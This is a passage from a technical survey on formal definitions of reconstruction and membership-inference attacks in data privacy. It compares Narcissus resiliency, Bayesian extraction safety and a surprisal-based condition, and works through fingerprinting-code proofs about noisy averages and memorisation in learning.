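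Another case is singling out, a concept from the European Union's data protection law. The attacker outputs a description and succeeds if it fits exactly one person in the dataset. Even with no release, a description that fits 1/n of the population will single somebody out of a dataset of n people about 37% of the time. An earlier definition by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim deals with this by limiting how common the description may be. Under Narcissus resiliency, the analyst tries the description on a fresh dataset, where it succeeds about as often. The two definitions aren't equivalent, and Cohen and colleagues leave the relation between them open.

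Cohen and colleagues slightly change how the analyst draws the datasets so that the test expresses differential privacy without loosening ε. The analyst takes two neighbours, S₀ and S₁, and tosses a coin to decide which one goes into the mechanism. The analyst then scores the attacker's output against both that dataset and the other one. If the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, it passes this test with the same ε and δ however a match is defined, because exchanging one neighbour for the other changes the probability of any output by no more than the guarantee allows.

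For the converse, suppose a mechanism violates pure DP. Then some set E of releases is more than e^ε times as likely under S₀ as under S₁. Suppose also that the attacker outputs the release unchanged, and that a match occurs when the dataset is S₀ and the release is in E. The attacker's score is half the probability of E under S₀ against the real dataset, and half the probability of E under S₁ against the other dataset. The first score is more than e^ε times the second, so the mechanism fails. When δ is positive, the same argument works but loses a factor of 2 in δ.

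The original definition can also express differential privacy, but less precisely, because it draws S and T independently. With only two possible datasets, S and T are the same half the time, so any output scores at least half as well against T as against S. A mechanism that violates pure DP at ε = 1 is therefore certain to fail the original test only for ε up to about 0.38, and every mechanism passes at ε = 0.7.

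### Passing without noise

With other choices of distribution, Narcissus resiliency is weaker than differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues give a mechanism that publishes the exact proportion of people in a survey who answered yes, with no added noise. The attacker must choose one participant and predict their answer. Suppose 30% of the population would say yes, and the survey reports 30.1%. The release barely helps the attacker, because the probability of a yes is now 30.1% for any one participant, compared with 30% for somebody in a fresh survey.

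The argument fails when yes answers are very rare. If one person in a million would say yes, and a survey of 1,000 people reports a single yes, the probability that any given participant said yes rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The mechanism therefore withholds the result when the proportion is too close to 0 or 1. For a survey of a million people, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the proof requires it to withhold any proportion below about 0.13% or above about 99.87%.

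This mechanism passes because the family of distributions contains only surveys of people drawn independently from one population, so the attacker knows the population but none of the individual answers. An informed attacker, who knows every answer but one, could subtract the known answers from the total to get the remaining one. The family therefore represents what the attacker may know, as the prior does in reconstruction robustness, and a mechanism that is safe for one family may fail for a larger one.

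### A hidden list of possible records

Kaplan and colleagues argue that Narcissus resiliency still assumes too much knowledge, because every attacker in effect knows the full population distribution. In their example, a dataset has n records, each a string of d random bits. The mechanism splits each record into pairs of bits and publishes whether the two bits in each pair are equal.

Suppose there are ten records of 100 bits each, and the release contains 50 answers about each record. The answers halve each record's surprisal, from 100 bits to 50, but each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attacker can't guess noticeably more than half the bits of any record, and has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing all of a particular record. It seems reasonable to say that nobody can reconstruct a record from this release.

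Suppose instead that the ten records are drawn from a randomly generated list of n¹⁰ strings, which for n = 10 is ten billion. An attacker who has the list can check every string on it against the published answers. The ten true records always fit, and a false string fits the answers for a particular record with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Even with ten billion strings to try, the chance of any false match is below one in 10,000, so the attacker almost always recovers the whole dataset.

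The list reduces each record's surprisal from 100 bits to 33, and 50 published answers are enough to supply the remaining 33 bits. Without the list, the same 50 answers leave the attacker with 50 bits to guess.

Narcissus resiliency requires the inequality to hold for every attacker once the distribution is fixed. Here, fixing the distribution means fixing the list. One possible attacker has that list written into its program, and this attacker counts under the definition regardless of how anyone would have obtained the list. Its output matches the real dataset almost always, and a fresh one with probability of about one in a billion. The mechanism therefore does not satisfy the definition, even if nobody has ever seen the list.

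### Nature and Prior

To represent an attacker who doesn't know the population, Kaplan and colleagues make the population itself random. They call the population distribution Nature, and the known family from which it comes Prior. Their test runs as follows:

1. Draw Nature from Prior.
2. Draw a dataset S from Nature and run the mechanism on it.
3. Let the attacker, who knows Prior but not Nature or S, see the release and output z.
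4. Draw a fresh dataset T from the same Nature.

A mechanism is Bayesian extraction-safe if, for every attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ

The inequality has the same form as before, but the probabilities now also average over the choice of Nature. The attacker's program must be fixed before anyone draws the list, so it can contain the list only by a very unlikely coincidence. In the example with ten records, no attacker can name any of them in full with probability above about one in 10¹⁴, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁴.

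T must come from the same Nature as S. An attacker may learn a great deal about the population from a release, as the insurer did from the study of smoking. A guess based only on such knowledge will do about as well on T as on S, so it doesn't count as a reconstruction. If T came from a newly drawn population, this general knowledge would look like a leak.

The definition also remains correct for trivial guesses. Kaplan and colleagues modify the hidden list so that half of all records are a string of zeros. An attacker can name that string after seeing an empty release, but the string would almost certainly appear in a fresh dataset too, so the attack gets no credit, as in the Mona Lisa example.

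The drawback is that safety now depends on the attacker not knowing the list. If the list leaks, the published answers expose every record, even though the mechanism passed the test. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this and say their definition doesn't provide the protection of differential privacy. They question whether an attacker with the list has really extracted the records from the release, since the list already contained them. In the extreme case, an attacker who already knew a record was in the dataset learns nothing by "recovering" it. Kaplan and colleagues ask where to draw the line if the attacker was 99% sure beforehand, or 10% sure.

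An attacker with the hidden list is a long way from that extreme. Any given string on the list had about one chance in a billion of being in the dataset. If the strings were genomes, the attacker would be like someone who had the DNA of everyone on Earth and could tell which ten people took part in a medical study. That is a serious breach of privacy by any ordinary standard, but it is closer to membership inference than to reconstruction, because the attacker already had every genome and learned only whose were in the study. Differential privacy would rule out this mechanism, because it uses no randomness and almost any change to one record is certain to change the release.

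The same list can also be knowledge about the dataset rather than the population. Suppose the records are independent random strings, and somebody gives the attacker a list of the ten true records mixed with ten billion decoys. The attacker runs the same search and gets the same result. A definition that limited only what the attacker knows about the dataset, beyond what follows from the population, would treat the two attackers differently. Kaplan and colleagues therefore want a definition to account for both kinds of knowledge, and they use a condition on surprisal to do this.

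### The force of a constructed example

One constructed example can prove that a general definition gives the wrong result in some case, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Real photo collections contain famous images, but neither paper measures how many real datasets have a baseline close to 1, or how often a population resembles a list that an attacker may or may not have.

An example is also useful only if people agree on the right verdict. It is hard to defend a definition that classifies a mechanism as safe when the mechanism publishes ten private photographs. The right verdict is less clear in the hidden-list example, where Narcissus resiliency and the Bayesian definition give opposite verdicts on the same release. Which definition is wrong depends on whether an attacker could obtain the list.

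## Constructed examples: why side information is measured in surprisal

Kaplan and colleagues built the hidden-list example on a release that is hard to judge even when no attacker has a list. The data are ten records of 100 random bits each, and the release consists of 500 bits, each the XOR of a pair of record bits (0 if the two are equal, 1 if they differ).

### Membership without extraction

This release memorises a great deal by two definitions from earlier research. Gavin Brown and colleagues measured memorisation by the mutual information between the dataset and the release, excluding whatever follows from the population. Here that is nd/2 = 500 bits, half of what the dataset contains, because each parity bit reduces the four possible values of a pair to two. Idan Attias and colleagues used membership inference. An attacker with a candidate record can compute its 50 parity bits and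 look for the same 50 in the release. A record from the dataset always matches, while a random record from outside it matches about once in 10¹⁴ tries.

Yet nobody can extract a record from the release alone, because it leaves each individual bit as uncertain as before. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish informational memorisation, which the parity release shows, from extractable memorisation, which it doesn't. They question whether informational memorisation should be called memorisation if no attacker can extract a record.

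The attacker with the list of ten billion strings does recover the records. Surprisal can measure how much the list and the release each contributed, but the split depends on which comes first. If the list comes first, it removes 67 of a record's 100 bits and the release removes the other 33. If the release comes first, each removes 50. Kaplan and colleagues count the side information first, then ask how much is left for the release to reveal.

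### Two attacks on an average

The same question arises with averages, which are more familiar. Three people each answer four yes/no questions, and the published proportions of yes answers to each question are 2/3, 1/3, 3/3 and 2/3. An attacker knows that two people answered 1011 and 1010. Multiplying the proportions by three gives totals of 2, 1, 3 and 2, and subtracting the known answers leaves 0111, which must be the third person's record.

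This attack works for any number of people and questions. An attacker who knows n − 1 records recovers the last one exactly, even with no prior knowledge of it.

Adding noise can stop the subtraction attack. Suppose ten people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the proportion of yes answers for each question. Kaplan and colleagues use a population in which each question has its own unknown rate of yes answers, but coin tosses keep the arithmetic simple. Multiplying each proportion by ten gives a total with an error of standard deviation 1. An attacker who subtracts the other nine people's answers from these totals gets each of the target's answers right about 69% of the time, and all 100 right about once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

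The same noise gives little protection against an attacker who holds two complete records, one from the dataset and one from an outsider, without knowing which is which. The attacker scores each record by how well its answers agree with the noisy proportions and picks the one with the higher score. With ten people and 100 questions, this choice is right about 97% of the time, and more questions make it more reliable.

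If the survey publishes the exact average, the subtracting attacker recovers a real record exactly, and the attacker with two candidates nearly always does too. A definition that counts exact recoveries doesn't distinguish between them, although the first attacker started with none of the record's 100 bits and the second was missing only one.

Kaplan and colleagues first try a version of their definition in which the attacker receives side information K, and the analyst compares the attacker's output with a fresh dataset T drawn from the population conditional on K. For the subtracting attacker, T contains the nine known records, so repeating one of them earns no credit. Recovering the tenth record does earn credit, because it almost never appears in T. But the attacker with two candidates also breaks this definition at small ε, since the chosen record is in the real dataset 97% of the time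 and in T only about half the time.

Raising ε to 0.7 would allow this factor of two. With enough questions, however, an attacker can also use the noisy average to pick the true record out of a hundred candidates, and the definition would have to allow a factor of a hundred to permit that attack. It would then allow the same factor to every attacker, including those who started with no side information.

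### Average information and single cases

The two attackers differ in how much information they had about the record beforehand. Mutual information would measure this correctly in this example, giving 99 bits for the pair of candidates and zero for the nine unrelated records, but only because every pair of candidates is equally informative.

Side information is often uneven, as in the leak that exposed the PINs of one customer in a hundred. Suppose a leak reveals all of a 100-bit random record one time in a thousand and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, it gives the attacker only 0.1 bits about the record. When the record does leak, a rule based on mutual information or conditional entropy would therefore attribute its reconstruction to the release, even though the attacker already had it.

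The same leak raises the attacker's average chance of naming the record from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 1,000. This is a gain of 90 bits on a logarithmic scale, or 900 times the mutual information. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that the ratio of this gain to the mutual information has no upper limit, so a small mutual information does not usefully bound the attacker's chance of guessing the record.

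Averaging the attacker's success at guessing can also hide exposures. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a secret has three equally likely values and an attacker sees a signal from one of two mechanisms. Both mechanisms let the attacker guess correctly two thirds of the time. The first leaves the attacker two-thirds sure whichever signal appears. The second has a signal that appears one time in six and reveals the secret completely, offset by another signal that leaves the attacker undecided between two values.

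Entropy has a further problem, because an attacker can be certain and wrong. *Belief in Information Flow* describes an attacker who is confident in the wrong password, tries it and fails. If the attacker had given that password a probability of 98% and two others 1% each, the failed login would raise the entropy of the attacker's beliefs from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, as though the attacker had lost information. The surprisal of the true password would fall from 6.6 bits to 1 bit, which reflects what the attacker learned much better.

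Saeidian and colleagues propose a measure for single outcomes, pointwise maximal leakage, which is the largest drop in surprisal that an outcome causes for any value of the secret. They also define a version for attackers with side information and show that side information can raise or lower the leakage. Both effects appear in the examples above. The parity release removes less surprisal for an attacker who has the list than for one who doesn't. The exact average of ten records removes about 8 of a record's 100 bits for an attacker who knows none of the others, and all 100 for one who knows the other nine.

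*The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) points out that measures of this kind can register more leakage after a few observations than they would if the attacker knew the true value. If misleading evidence raises a rare value's probability from 0.1% to 50%, the pointwise maximal leakage is 9 bits. If more evidence then shows that the true value is the common one, the leakage falls to almost zero. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this by calculating surprisal only for a record that the attacker has named correctly.

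Averages remain suitable for claims about a whole population. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) derives a lower bound on the expected error of any reconstruction of a training image, even by an attacker who knows all the other images and observes every step of DP-SGD. The bound combines the entropy of the images with the mutual information between the target and the training run, given the other records. For images described by m numbers, each additional m bits of mutual information roughly halves the smallest typical error the bound allows. Because the guarantee is an average over the population, it could hold by a wide margin even if a few people's images were exposed.

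### The surprisal condition

Kaplan and colleagues therefore count a hit only if the side information had left enough of the record's surprisal in place. A mechanism is safe under their definition if, for every attacker and every kind of side information,

Pr[z ∈ S and h(z | K, S∖z) ≥ ξ·h(z | S∖z)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z ∈ T] + δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the real dataset, and z is the record that the attacker names after seeing the release and K.
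- K is the side information, which can depend in any way on the dataset and on the population.
- S∖z is the dataset with z taken out.
- h(z | S∖z) is the surprisal of z for someone who knows all the other records and the family of possible populations (Prior), but has neither K nor the release.
- h(z | K, S∖z) is the surprisal of z for someone who has K as well.
- ξ is the share of the surprisal that must remain for a hit to count.
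- T is a fresh dataset from the same population, drawn conditional on K.
- ε and δ set how far the attacker may exceed the baseline, as before.

To calculate either surprisal, the analyst removes a random record from the dataset and finds the probability that this record was z, given the remaining records and possibly K. The calculation does not use the release.

Both surprisals assume knowledge of the other records because those records already provide information about the population. Suppose that every rate of yes answers to some question is equally likely at first, and that eight of the other nine people said yes. The probability that the tenth also said yes is then 9/11. If K is only the fact that most people answer yes, it adds little to this, and the condition hardly counts it against the attacker. For the subtracting attacker, K consists of exactly the other records, so the two surprisals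 are equal for any population, and the hit counts at any ξ up to 1.

By contrast, if the attacker with two candidates knows the other nine records, they can see that neither candidate is among them, so the missing record must be one of the two. That leaves 1 bit of surprisal out of 100. The table applies the condition to ten records of 100 random bits, with ξ = 0.5.

| Side information | Surprisal left (bits) | Share left | Does a hit count? | Chance that the named record is in T |
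|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | Yes | 1 in 10²⁹ |
| The other nine records | 100 | 1 | Yes | 1 in 10²⁹ |
| A list of ten billion strings | 33 | 0.33 | No | 1 in a billion |
| Two candidates | 1 | 0.01 | No | 1 in 2 |
| The record itself | 0 | 0 | No | 1 |

When the attacker has the list, the comparison with T alone would count the attack as a reconstruction, as Narcissus resiliency does. The surprisal condition excludes it because the list had already removed two thirds of the surprisal.

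The surprisal condition can't replace the comparison with T either. If half of all records are a string of zeros, that string has a surprisal of 1 bit with or without K, so the share of surprisal left is 1 and guessing the string counts as a hit. Only the comparison with T shows that the guess is trivial.

### The role of ξ

At ξ = 0, every exact hit counts, while at ξ = 1 a hit counts only if the side information did not make the record more probable. A larger ξ therefore excludes more attacks and gives a weaker guarantee.

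Because surprisal is a logarithm, at ξ = 0.5 side information can raise the record's probability to its square root before hits stop counting. For a random four-digit PIN, this is an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An attacker who has seen two digits is exactly at the limit, and one who has seen three is beyond it.

The parity release shows why the choice of ξ matters. An attacker who knows the first bit of every pair in a record can use the parity bits to work out the second. The side information alone leaves 50 of the record's 100 bits unknown, so the reconstruction counts as a hit for any ξ up to 0.5, and the mechanism fails.

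At ξ = 0.7, the mechanism passes. A hit now counts only when the side information leaves at least 70 bits, and the release supplies only 50 bits about each record. Even the best guess at a particular record succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Since there are ten records, a δ of 10⁻⁵ is enough. (This assumes that the mechanism lists the records in random order, so the order conveys nothing.) Whether the same release is safe depends on whether the analyst cares about attackers who already know half of a record.

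Kaplan and colleagues do not recommend a value for ξ. Their main example of a safe mechanism, a noisy average, meets the condition for any fixed ξ above zero if the noise is large enough.

### Near matches

An attacker rarely needs a perfect copy, so Kaplan and colleagues cover near matches with a targeted relation, a rule for whether the attacker's output z matches one particular record x. For example, z might match if it differs from x in at most four bits, or if it gets a certain part of x right. The surprisal condition then applies to x instead of z, because an incomplete or slightly wrong copy may not be a possible record and would then have no useful surprisal.

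The rule must tie each match to a single record. An output that lists the first three bits of every record reveals something about the whole dataset, but it gives the analyst no single x whose surprisal they could test.

Near matches also complicate the comparison with T. In an example by Kaplan and colleagues, a release lets an attacker reconstruct Bob's picture to within 0.1%. Without the release, getting within 0.1% would have been hard, but getting within 0.11% would have been easy. They think it is reasonable to call this a reconstruction and equally reasonable not to. The general definition therefore allows a looser rule for T than for S. If the analyst accepts an error of 0.11% for T, the baseline is high and the attack counts for little or nothing.

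The surprisal condition does not exclude every partial match that side information makes easy. Suppose the attacker wants only a ten-bit diagnosis field and has two candidates for it. The whole record still has 91 of its 100 bits of surprisal, 1 for the diagnosis and 90 for everything else. Choosing the right diagnosis therefore counts as a hit at ξ = 0.5, whereas choosing the right record from two complete candidates does not. To treat the two cases alike, an analyst would have to calculate the surprisal of the field itself, which the side information reduces from 10 bits to 1.

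### Choices left open

Kaplan and colleagues call their choice of which surprisals to compare "somewhat arbitrary" and mention several alternatives, one of which replaces S∖z with an independent dataset D from the same population. A checksum K, the bitwise XOR of all ten records, shows what difference this could make. K alone gives no information about any one record, but someone who also knows the other nine can compute it.

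If the condition uses S∖z, the surprisal given K is zero, so no hit by an attacker with the checksum counts, even if the mechanism publishes the entire dataset. If it uses D instead, the surprisal stays at 100 bits and every hit counts. A mechanism that publishes everything still fails the original definition, because the mechanism must also be safe against attackers with no side information. But the original definition can give strange results for an individual attack.

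Another alternative applies the surprisal condition to hits on T as well as on S. In the original version, an attacker who sometimes names a record copied from K gets no credit for it but raises the baseline, because the record is also in T. Attackers can usually avoid this penalty by submitting a blank page instead.

The contents of Prior can matter more than either of these choices. If the list of ten billion strings is side information, it leaves 33 of the record's 100 bits of surprisal, so hits don't count at ξ = 0.5. If the analyst treats the list as public knowledge and builds it into Prior, the record has only 33 bits of surprisal, and the attacker needs no side information. The share left is then 1 and the same hits count, even though the attacker knows and does the same things in both cases.

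### Confirming what the attacker suspected

An obvious objection to the surprisal condition is that it excludes some attacks that do real harm. For example, a journalist might have the medical files of two politicians and know that one of them is a patient at an addiction clinic. If the clinic publishes noisy averages of its patients' records, the journalist may be able to tell which one. The hit doesn't count because the release has supplied only one bit, a tiny share of the information in either file, even though that bit reveals which politician is the patient.

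Kaplan and colleagues reply that their definition "is not a privacy definition". They accept that a mechanism that satisfies it may still reveal sensitive bits. They want to prevent attackers from extracting large parts of a dataset or of a record, and they made the definition as permissive as that aim allowed. In their view, every reconstruction breaches privacy, but so do many other disclosures.

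This is a good answer in the journalist's case. The journalist already had both files and learned only who was in the dataset, which is membership inference. A clinic that wants to prevent membership inference can use differential privacy with a small budget, or another guarantee designed for membership.

The reply is less convincing when the attacker has part of a record and the release supplies the rest. At ξ = 0.5, if a thief who has seen three digits of a PIN recovers the fourth from a release, the recovery doesn't count as a hit, because only a quarter of the surprisal was left. But the thief did not have that digit before, and membership was never in doubt. The amount of uncounted information can be much larger for long records. If a record has a million bits of surprisal and the side information removes slightly more than half, the release could supply nearly 500,000 bits and no hit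 would be counted. A smaller ξ reduces the problem but requires more noise or less detail in the release.

Levi and Dagan (2026) draw the line between membership inference and reconstruction differently. In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, the attacker compiles a list of candidate records, and the training data are then drawn from it at random. After training, the attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those that pass. For n training records the list has n²/δ entries, or a million for 100 records and δ = 0.01. If the test's false-positive rate is low enough, of order δ²/n², the attacker probably keeps no candidates from outside the training data. Levi and Dagan call this reconstruction, but under the surprisal condition it would not count for long records, because a record's surprisal given a list of a million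 candidates is only about 20 bits.

Another constructed attack works without a list of complete records. It divides the possible records into categories, and within each category it groups the coordinates into blocks, where all coordinates in a block have the same value. The attacker knows the blocks but not their values, and uses the trained model to work out one candidate per category before running the membership test. A record with 100 million coordinates would have 100 blocks, so the attacker gets about 100 bits from the model that were not in any list.

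This attack is harder to dismiss as confirmation of something the attacker already had. It counts in full if the analyst treats the blocks as part of Prior. But if the analyst treats them as side information, they remove all but about a millionth of the record's surprisal, and the surprisal condition excludes the attack at any ordinary ξ.

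## Proof: a noisy average that resists reconstruction but reveals membership

Differential privacy already prevents reconstruction, so a weaker definition is only worth having if it permits useful releases that differential privacy rules out. Kaplan and colleagues prove that their definition does, using one of the simplest releases. The dataset is a table of bits with n rows and d columns, such as n people's answers to d yes-or-no questions, and the mechanism must publish the proportion of yes answers in every column to within some error α. This is the marginals problem, which becomes very hard to solve privately when there are many more columns than people.

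### Fingerprinting codes

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that a mechanism with ordinary privacy parameters needs n to be at least about √d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds even if the mechanism may be wrong by 1/3 in every column, for example by reporting 67% where everybody said yes. Without privacy, a sample of order log d people has averages that represent the population. For ten billion columns, √d is 100,000 and the natural logarithm of d is about 23.

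The proof uses a fingerprinting code, a tool from copyright protection that Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced. A film distributor hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. Pirates can compare and mix their copies, but they can find the hidden bits only where their copies differ. Wherever all their codewords have the same bit, the pirated film has it too. A fingerprinting code chooses the codewords so that the distributor can trace any such film to at least one pirate and almost never accuses an innocent customer. Gábor Tardos later found codes that work against n pirates with codewords of roughly n² bits, which is close to the shortest possible.

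Bun and colleagues use the pirates' codewords as the rows of a dataset. If a column contains only ones, a mechanism with an error of at most 1/3 reports at least 2/3, which rounds to 1. Likewise, the reported average for a column of zeros rounds to 0. The rounded averages therefore behave like a pirated film, and the tracing algorithm can name somebody whose row was in the dataset. If the data holder had left that row out, the algorithm would almost never have named its owner. One row has a large effect on the release, so the mechanism can't satisfy differential privacy. The argument works whenever d exceeds roughly n².

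For smaller errors, Bun and colleagues raise the required n to about √d/α. In *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), Steinke and Ullman make the original bound tight by showing that n must grow like √(d·log(1/δ))/ε.

Kaplan and colleagues use a slightly simplified version of Tardos's construction as their family of populations:

1. For each column, draw a rate p uniformly between 0 and 1.
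2. Make a list of N records, in which each bit is 1 with its column's probability p.
3. Pick n different records from the list at random. These are the dataset.

Tardos drew the rates from a different distribution, but Cynthia Dwork and colleagues later showed that tracing also works with uniform ones.

### How accurate averages reveal membership

Suppose a tracer has someone's complete record, knows the rate for each column, and wants to know whether the record was in the dataset. In each column, the tracer subtracts the rate from both the published average and the person's bit, multiplies the two differences, and adds up the products over all columns. For an outsider, positive and negative products tend to cancel, so the total stays near zero. A member's bit shifts the average towards itself in every column, though only by about 1/n of the distance. For uniform rates, a member's total averages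 d/(6n), while the random spread grows only like √d, so with enough columns members' totals separate completely from outsiders'.

Adding noise does not hide membership if the averages remain accurate. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Gaussian data and adapts the argument to bits. The attack works when d is large compared with n + α²n², however the mechanism computes its answers. This is because the mechanism has no access to the true rates, which it could otherwise publish while ignoring the dataset. It therefore can't set its errors to cancel the members' influence on its answers.

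The tracer already had the whole record and learned only whether it was in the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues therefore classify fingerprinting attacks as membership inference, and ask whether a mechanism could allow these attacks and still prevent reconstruction.

### The exact average

With no side information, even the exact average is safe from reconstruction. An attacker learns how many people said yes to each question, but every arrangement of those answers among the n people is equally likely, and the arrangement for one question gives no information about the arrangement for another. Knowing the rates wouldn't help, because they add nothing once the exact totals are known.

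The proof uses the columns in which between a quarter and three quarters of people said yes, which Kaplan and colleagues call lukewarm. In such a column, a guess at one person's answer is right with probability at most 3/4. About half of all columns are lukewarm when the rates are uniform, but the proof requires only a fifth. With 1,000 columns, of which at least 200 are lukewarm, the chance of guessing one person's whole record is at most 0.75²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵. The chance of matching any of 1,000 people's records is at most 1 in 10²². A close copy is also very unlikely, because for large d the attacker will almost certainly get at least a fifth of the lukewarm columns wrong in every record, and so at least 4% of the record's bits.

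If the analyst accepts copies with more errors than that, the result needs a correction. Suppose there are 1,000 people and a billion columns, and the attacker submits the majority answer to every question. The submission agrees with 75.025% of a participant's answers on average, and with 74.975% of an outsider's. The difference is half a million columns, almost forty standard deviations. If a match means at most 25% errors, the submission matches the participants and almost never matches anybody else, although it only describes an average person. To correct for this, Kaplan and colleagues allow a slightly larger error when they compare the submission with a fresh dataset. The extra allowance shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. With this allowance, they prove that the exact average is safe for any error rate the analyst chooses.

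None of this survives the subtraction attack by someone who knows the other n − 1 records.

### The noisy average, step by step

Kaplan and colleagues add Laplace noise of scale 1/(ε̂n) to each average. Replacing one person's record changes each average by at most 1/n, so each column satisfies pure DP with budget ε̂. But the record affects all d columns, so the budgets add up to ε = ε̂d. Usually ε̂ is made smaller as d grows. Kaplan and colleagues keep it constant, so the total privacy guarantee soon becomes useless against membership inference. Collecting more people doesn't reduce ε, because the noise shrinks as n grows.

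The proof that this mechanism prevents reconstruction starts with an inequality that holds for any pure DP mechanism and any population. Suppose the attacker succeeds only by naming a record that has at least H bits of surprisal given the side information and all the other records.

1. Pick one record v at random from the dataset. If the attacker has named a record in the dataset, v is that record with probability at least 1/n. The attacker's chance of scoring is therefore at most n times the chance of scoring by naming v.
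2. Replace v with a row of zeros before running the mechanism, and leave the side information as it is. By pure DP, this reduces the chance of naming v by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. The release no longer depends on v, so the attacker has only the side information and the other records to go on. Any name that could score is then right with probability at most 2^(−H).

Putting the steps together gives

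Pr[the attacker scores] ≤ n·e^ε·2^(−H)

This is close to the limit on the posterior for a single record. The factor n appears because the attacker may name any of the n people, and it disappears if the attacker must commit to one target in advance. Under approximate DP, step 2 adds δ and step 1 multiplies it by n, so the right-hand side gains a term nδ.

As with the single-record bound, the side information must not depend on the noise. The records may be correlated, because H is defined for an attacker who already knows all the others. For an identical twin whose sister is in the dataset, H is zero and the inequality gives no protection.

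With n = 1,000, H = 100 bits and a total budget of ε = 20, the chance of a reconstruction is at most 4 in 10¹⁹, although the membership formula allows an accuracy of 99.9999998%. The limit on reconstruction is 2 in 10¹⁰ at ε = 40 and 9% at ε = 60, and from about ε = 62.4 upwards there is no limit. The limit rises quickly because each extra unit of budget multiplies it by about 2.7. Side information that halves the surprisal to 50 bits also raises the limit at ε = 20, to about 4 in 10,000.

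The proof still has to show that a record in Tardos's instance has enough surprisal. If k of the other n − 1 people said yes to a question, the probability that the missing person did is (k + 1)/(n + 1), by Laplace's rule of succession. In a lukewarm column, neither answer has a probability much above 3/4, so the true answer has a surprisal of at least log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. With d/5 lukewarm columns, every possible record has at least 0.083d bits.

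Both the budget and the surprisal therefore grow in proportion to d. The surprisal condition requires a share ξ of the record's surprisal to remain, so H is at least 0.083ξd, or 0.0575ξd in natural-log units. The budget is ε̂d, so if ε̂ is below 0.0575ξ, the chance of a reconstruction shrinks exponentially as columns are added. Kaplan and colleagues leave the constants unspecified.

### How many people and columns it takes

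At ξ = 0.5, the budget per column has to stay below 0.0288. Suppose there are d = 10 billion columns and 50,000 people (half of √d). A per-column budget of ε̂ = 0.025 gives a total budget of 250 million. A qualifying record has at least 415 million bits of surprisal left, or 288 million nats, so the inequality limits the probability of reconstruction to less than 10^(−16,000,000).

The averages are also accurate. The noise has a scale of 0.0008, and with 95% probability all ten billion published averages are within 0.021 of the exact ones. Under ordinary differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard formula for Gaussian noise requires about 235 million people to get errors this small.

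Comparing n with √d is only a rough guide to whether differential privacy is possible, since the lower bound omits constants. Calculating how well the tracer does is more direct. In this example, a member's score averages about 33,000, while an outsider's averages zero with a standard deviation of 94. The table includes two smaller cases.

| Columns | People | √d | Budget per column | Largest error (95% probability) | Gap between members and outsiders, in standard deviations |
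|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 355 |
| 5 million | 2,220 | 2,236 | 0.025 | 0.33 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 170 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 10 |

With the proof's constants, n can be below √d only in tables of about five million columns or more, and only at the very loose accuracy of ±1/3. The last row uses a more careful count of the surprisal. The figure of 0.083 bits per column holds even for the most predictable possible record, and it ignores four fifths of the columns. Records in the dataset almost always have close to 0.72 bits per column, the average over uniform rates. At ξ = 0.5, this permits a budget of nearly 0.25 per column, ten times as much. A table of 40,000 columns and 170 people then has n below √d, although errors of up to a third would make most such tables useless.

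### Proofs that learning requires memorisation

Several theorems state that a model can't be accurate without memorising its training data. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove one for learners that minimise a convex loss, in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They define memorisation by membership inference, with an adversary who knows the population. In their hard case, each record is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. The model is a vector of length at most 1, and its loss on a record is minus their inner product. If the number of training records, n, is about as small as the learner's accuracy allows, and d is at least of order n² log n, an adversary can recognise a constant fraction of the training records, up to logarithmic factors, while rarely mistaking an outsider for a member.

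This is Tardos's instance in another form. The vector with the lowest loss on the training data points in the direction of the average record, so a learner can compute it from the column averages alone. The learner can also use the noisy averages instead. The noise shrinks like 1/n and the sampling error like 1/√n, so for large n the noise makes little difference to the model. By post-processing, a model computed this way reveals no more than the noisy averages do. In Attias and colleagues' version, the rates are all close to 1/2 when the required error is small, so each column has almost a full bit of surprisal, which allows a larger budget.

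The theorem is correct, but on this instance it proves only that membership must be detectable. Kaplan and colleagues show that a learner can meet the same accuracy requirement without letting anyone extract a record they knew little about beforehand. The theorem therefore does not prove that accurate models must contain recoverable copies of their training data.

A later result fits this reading. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) look for the error level below which a learner that uses few records must expose a constant fraction of them to tracing. For a range of problems, including the one Attias and colleagues studied, this level matches the lowest error differential privacy can achieve. Above it, some learners don't expose a single record. So in these problems, memorisation is necessary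 at nearly the same accuracies at which differential privacy is impossible.

The argument does not extend to every theorem of this kind. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies populations of many small groups. In one of its tasks, the members of each group share a few fixed bits, their other bits are random, and the model has to classify new records by group. If the training data contain only one member of a group, the learner can't distinguish the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep nearly all of that member's bits. When the groups are equally common and there are as many of them as training records, about 37% of the records are the only one from their group.

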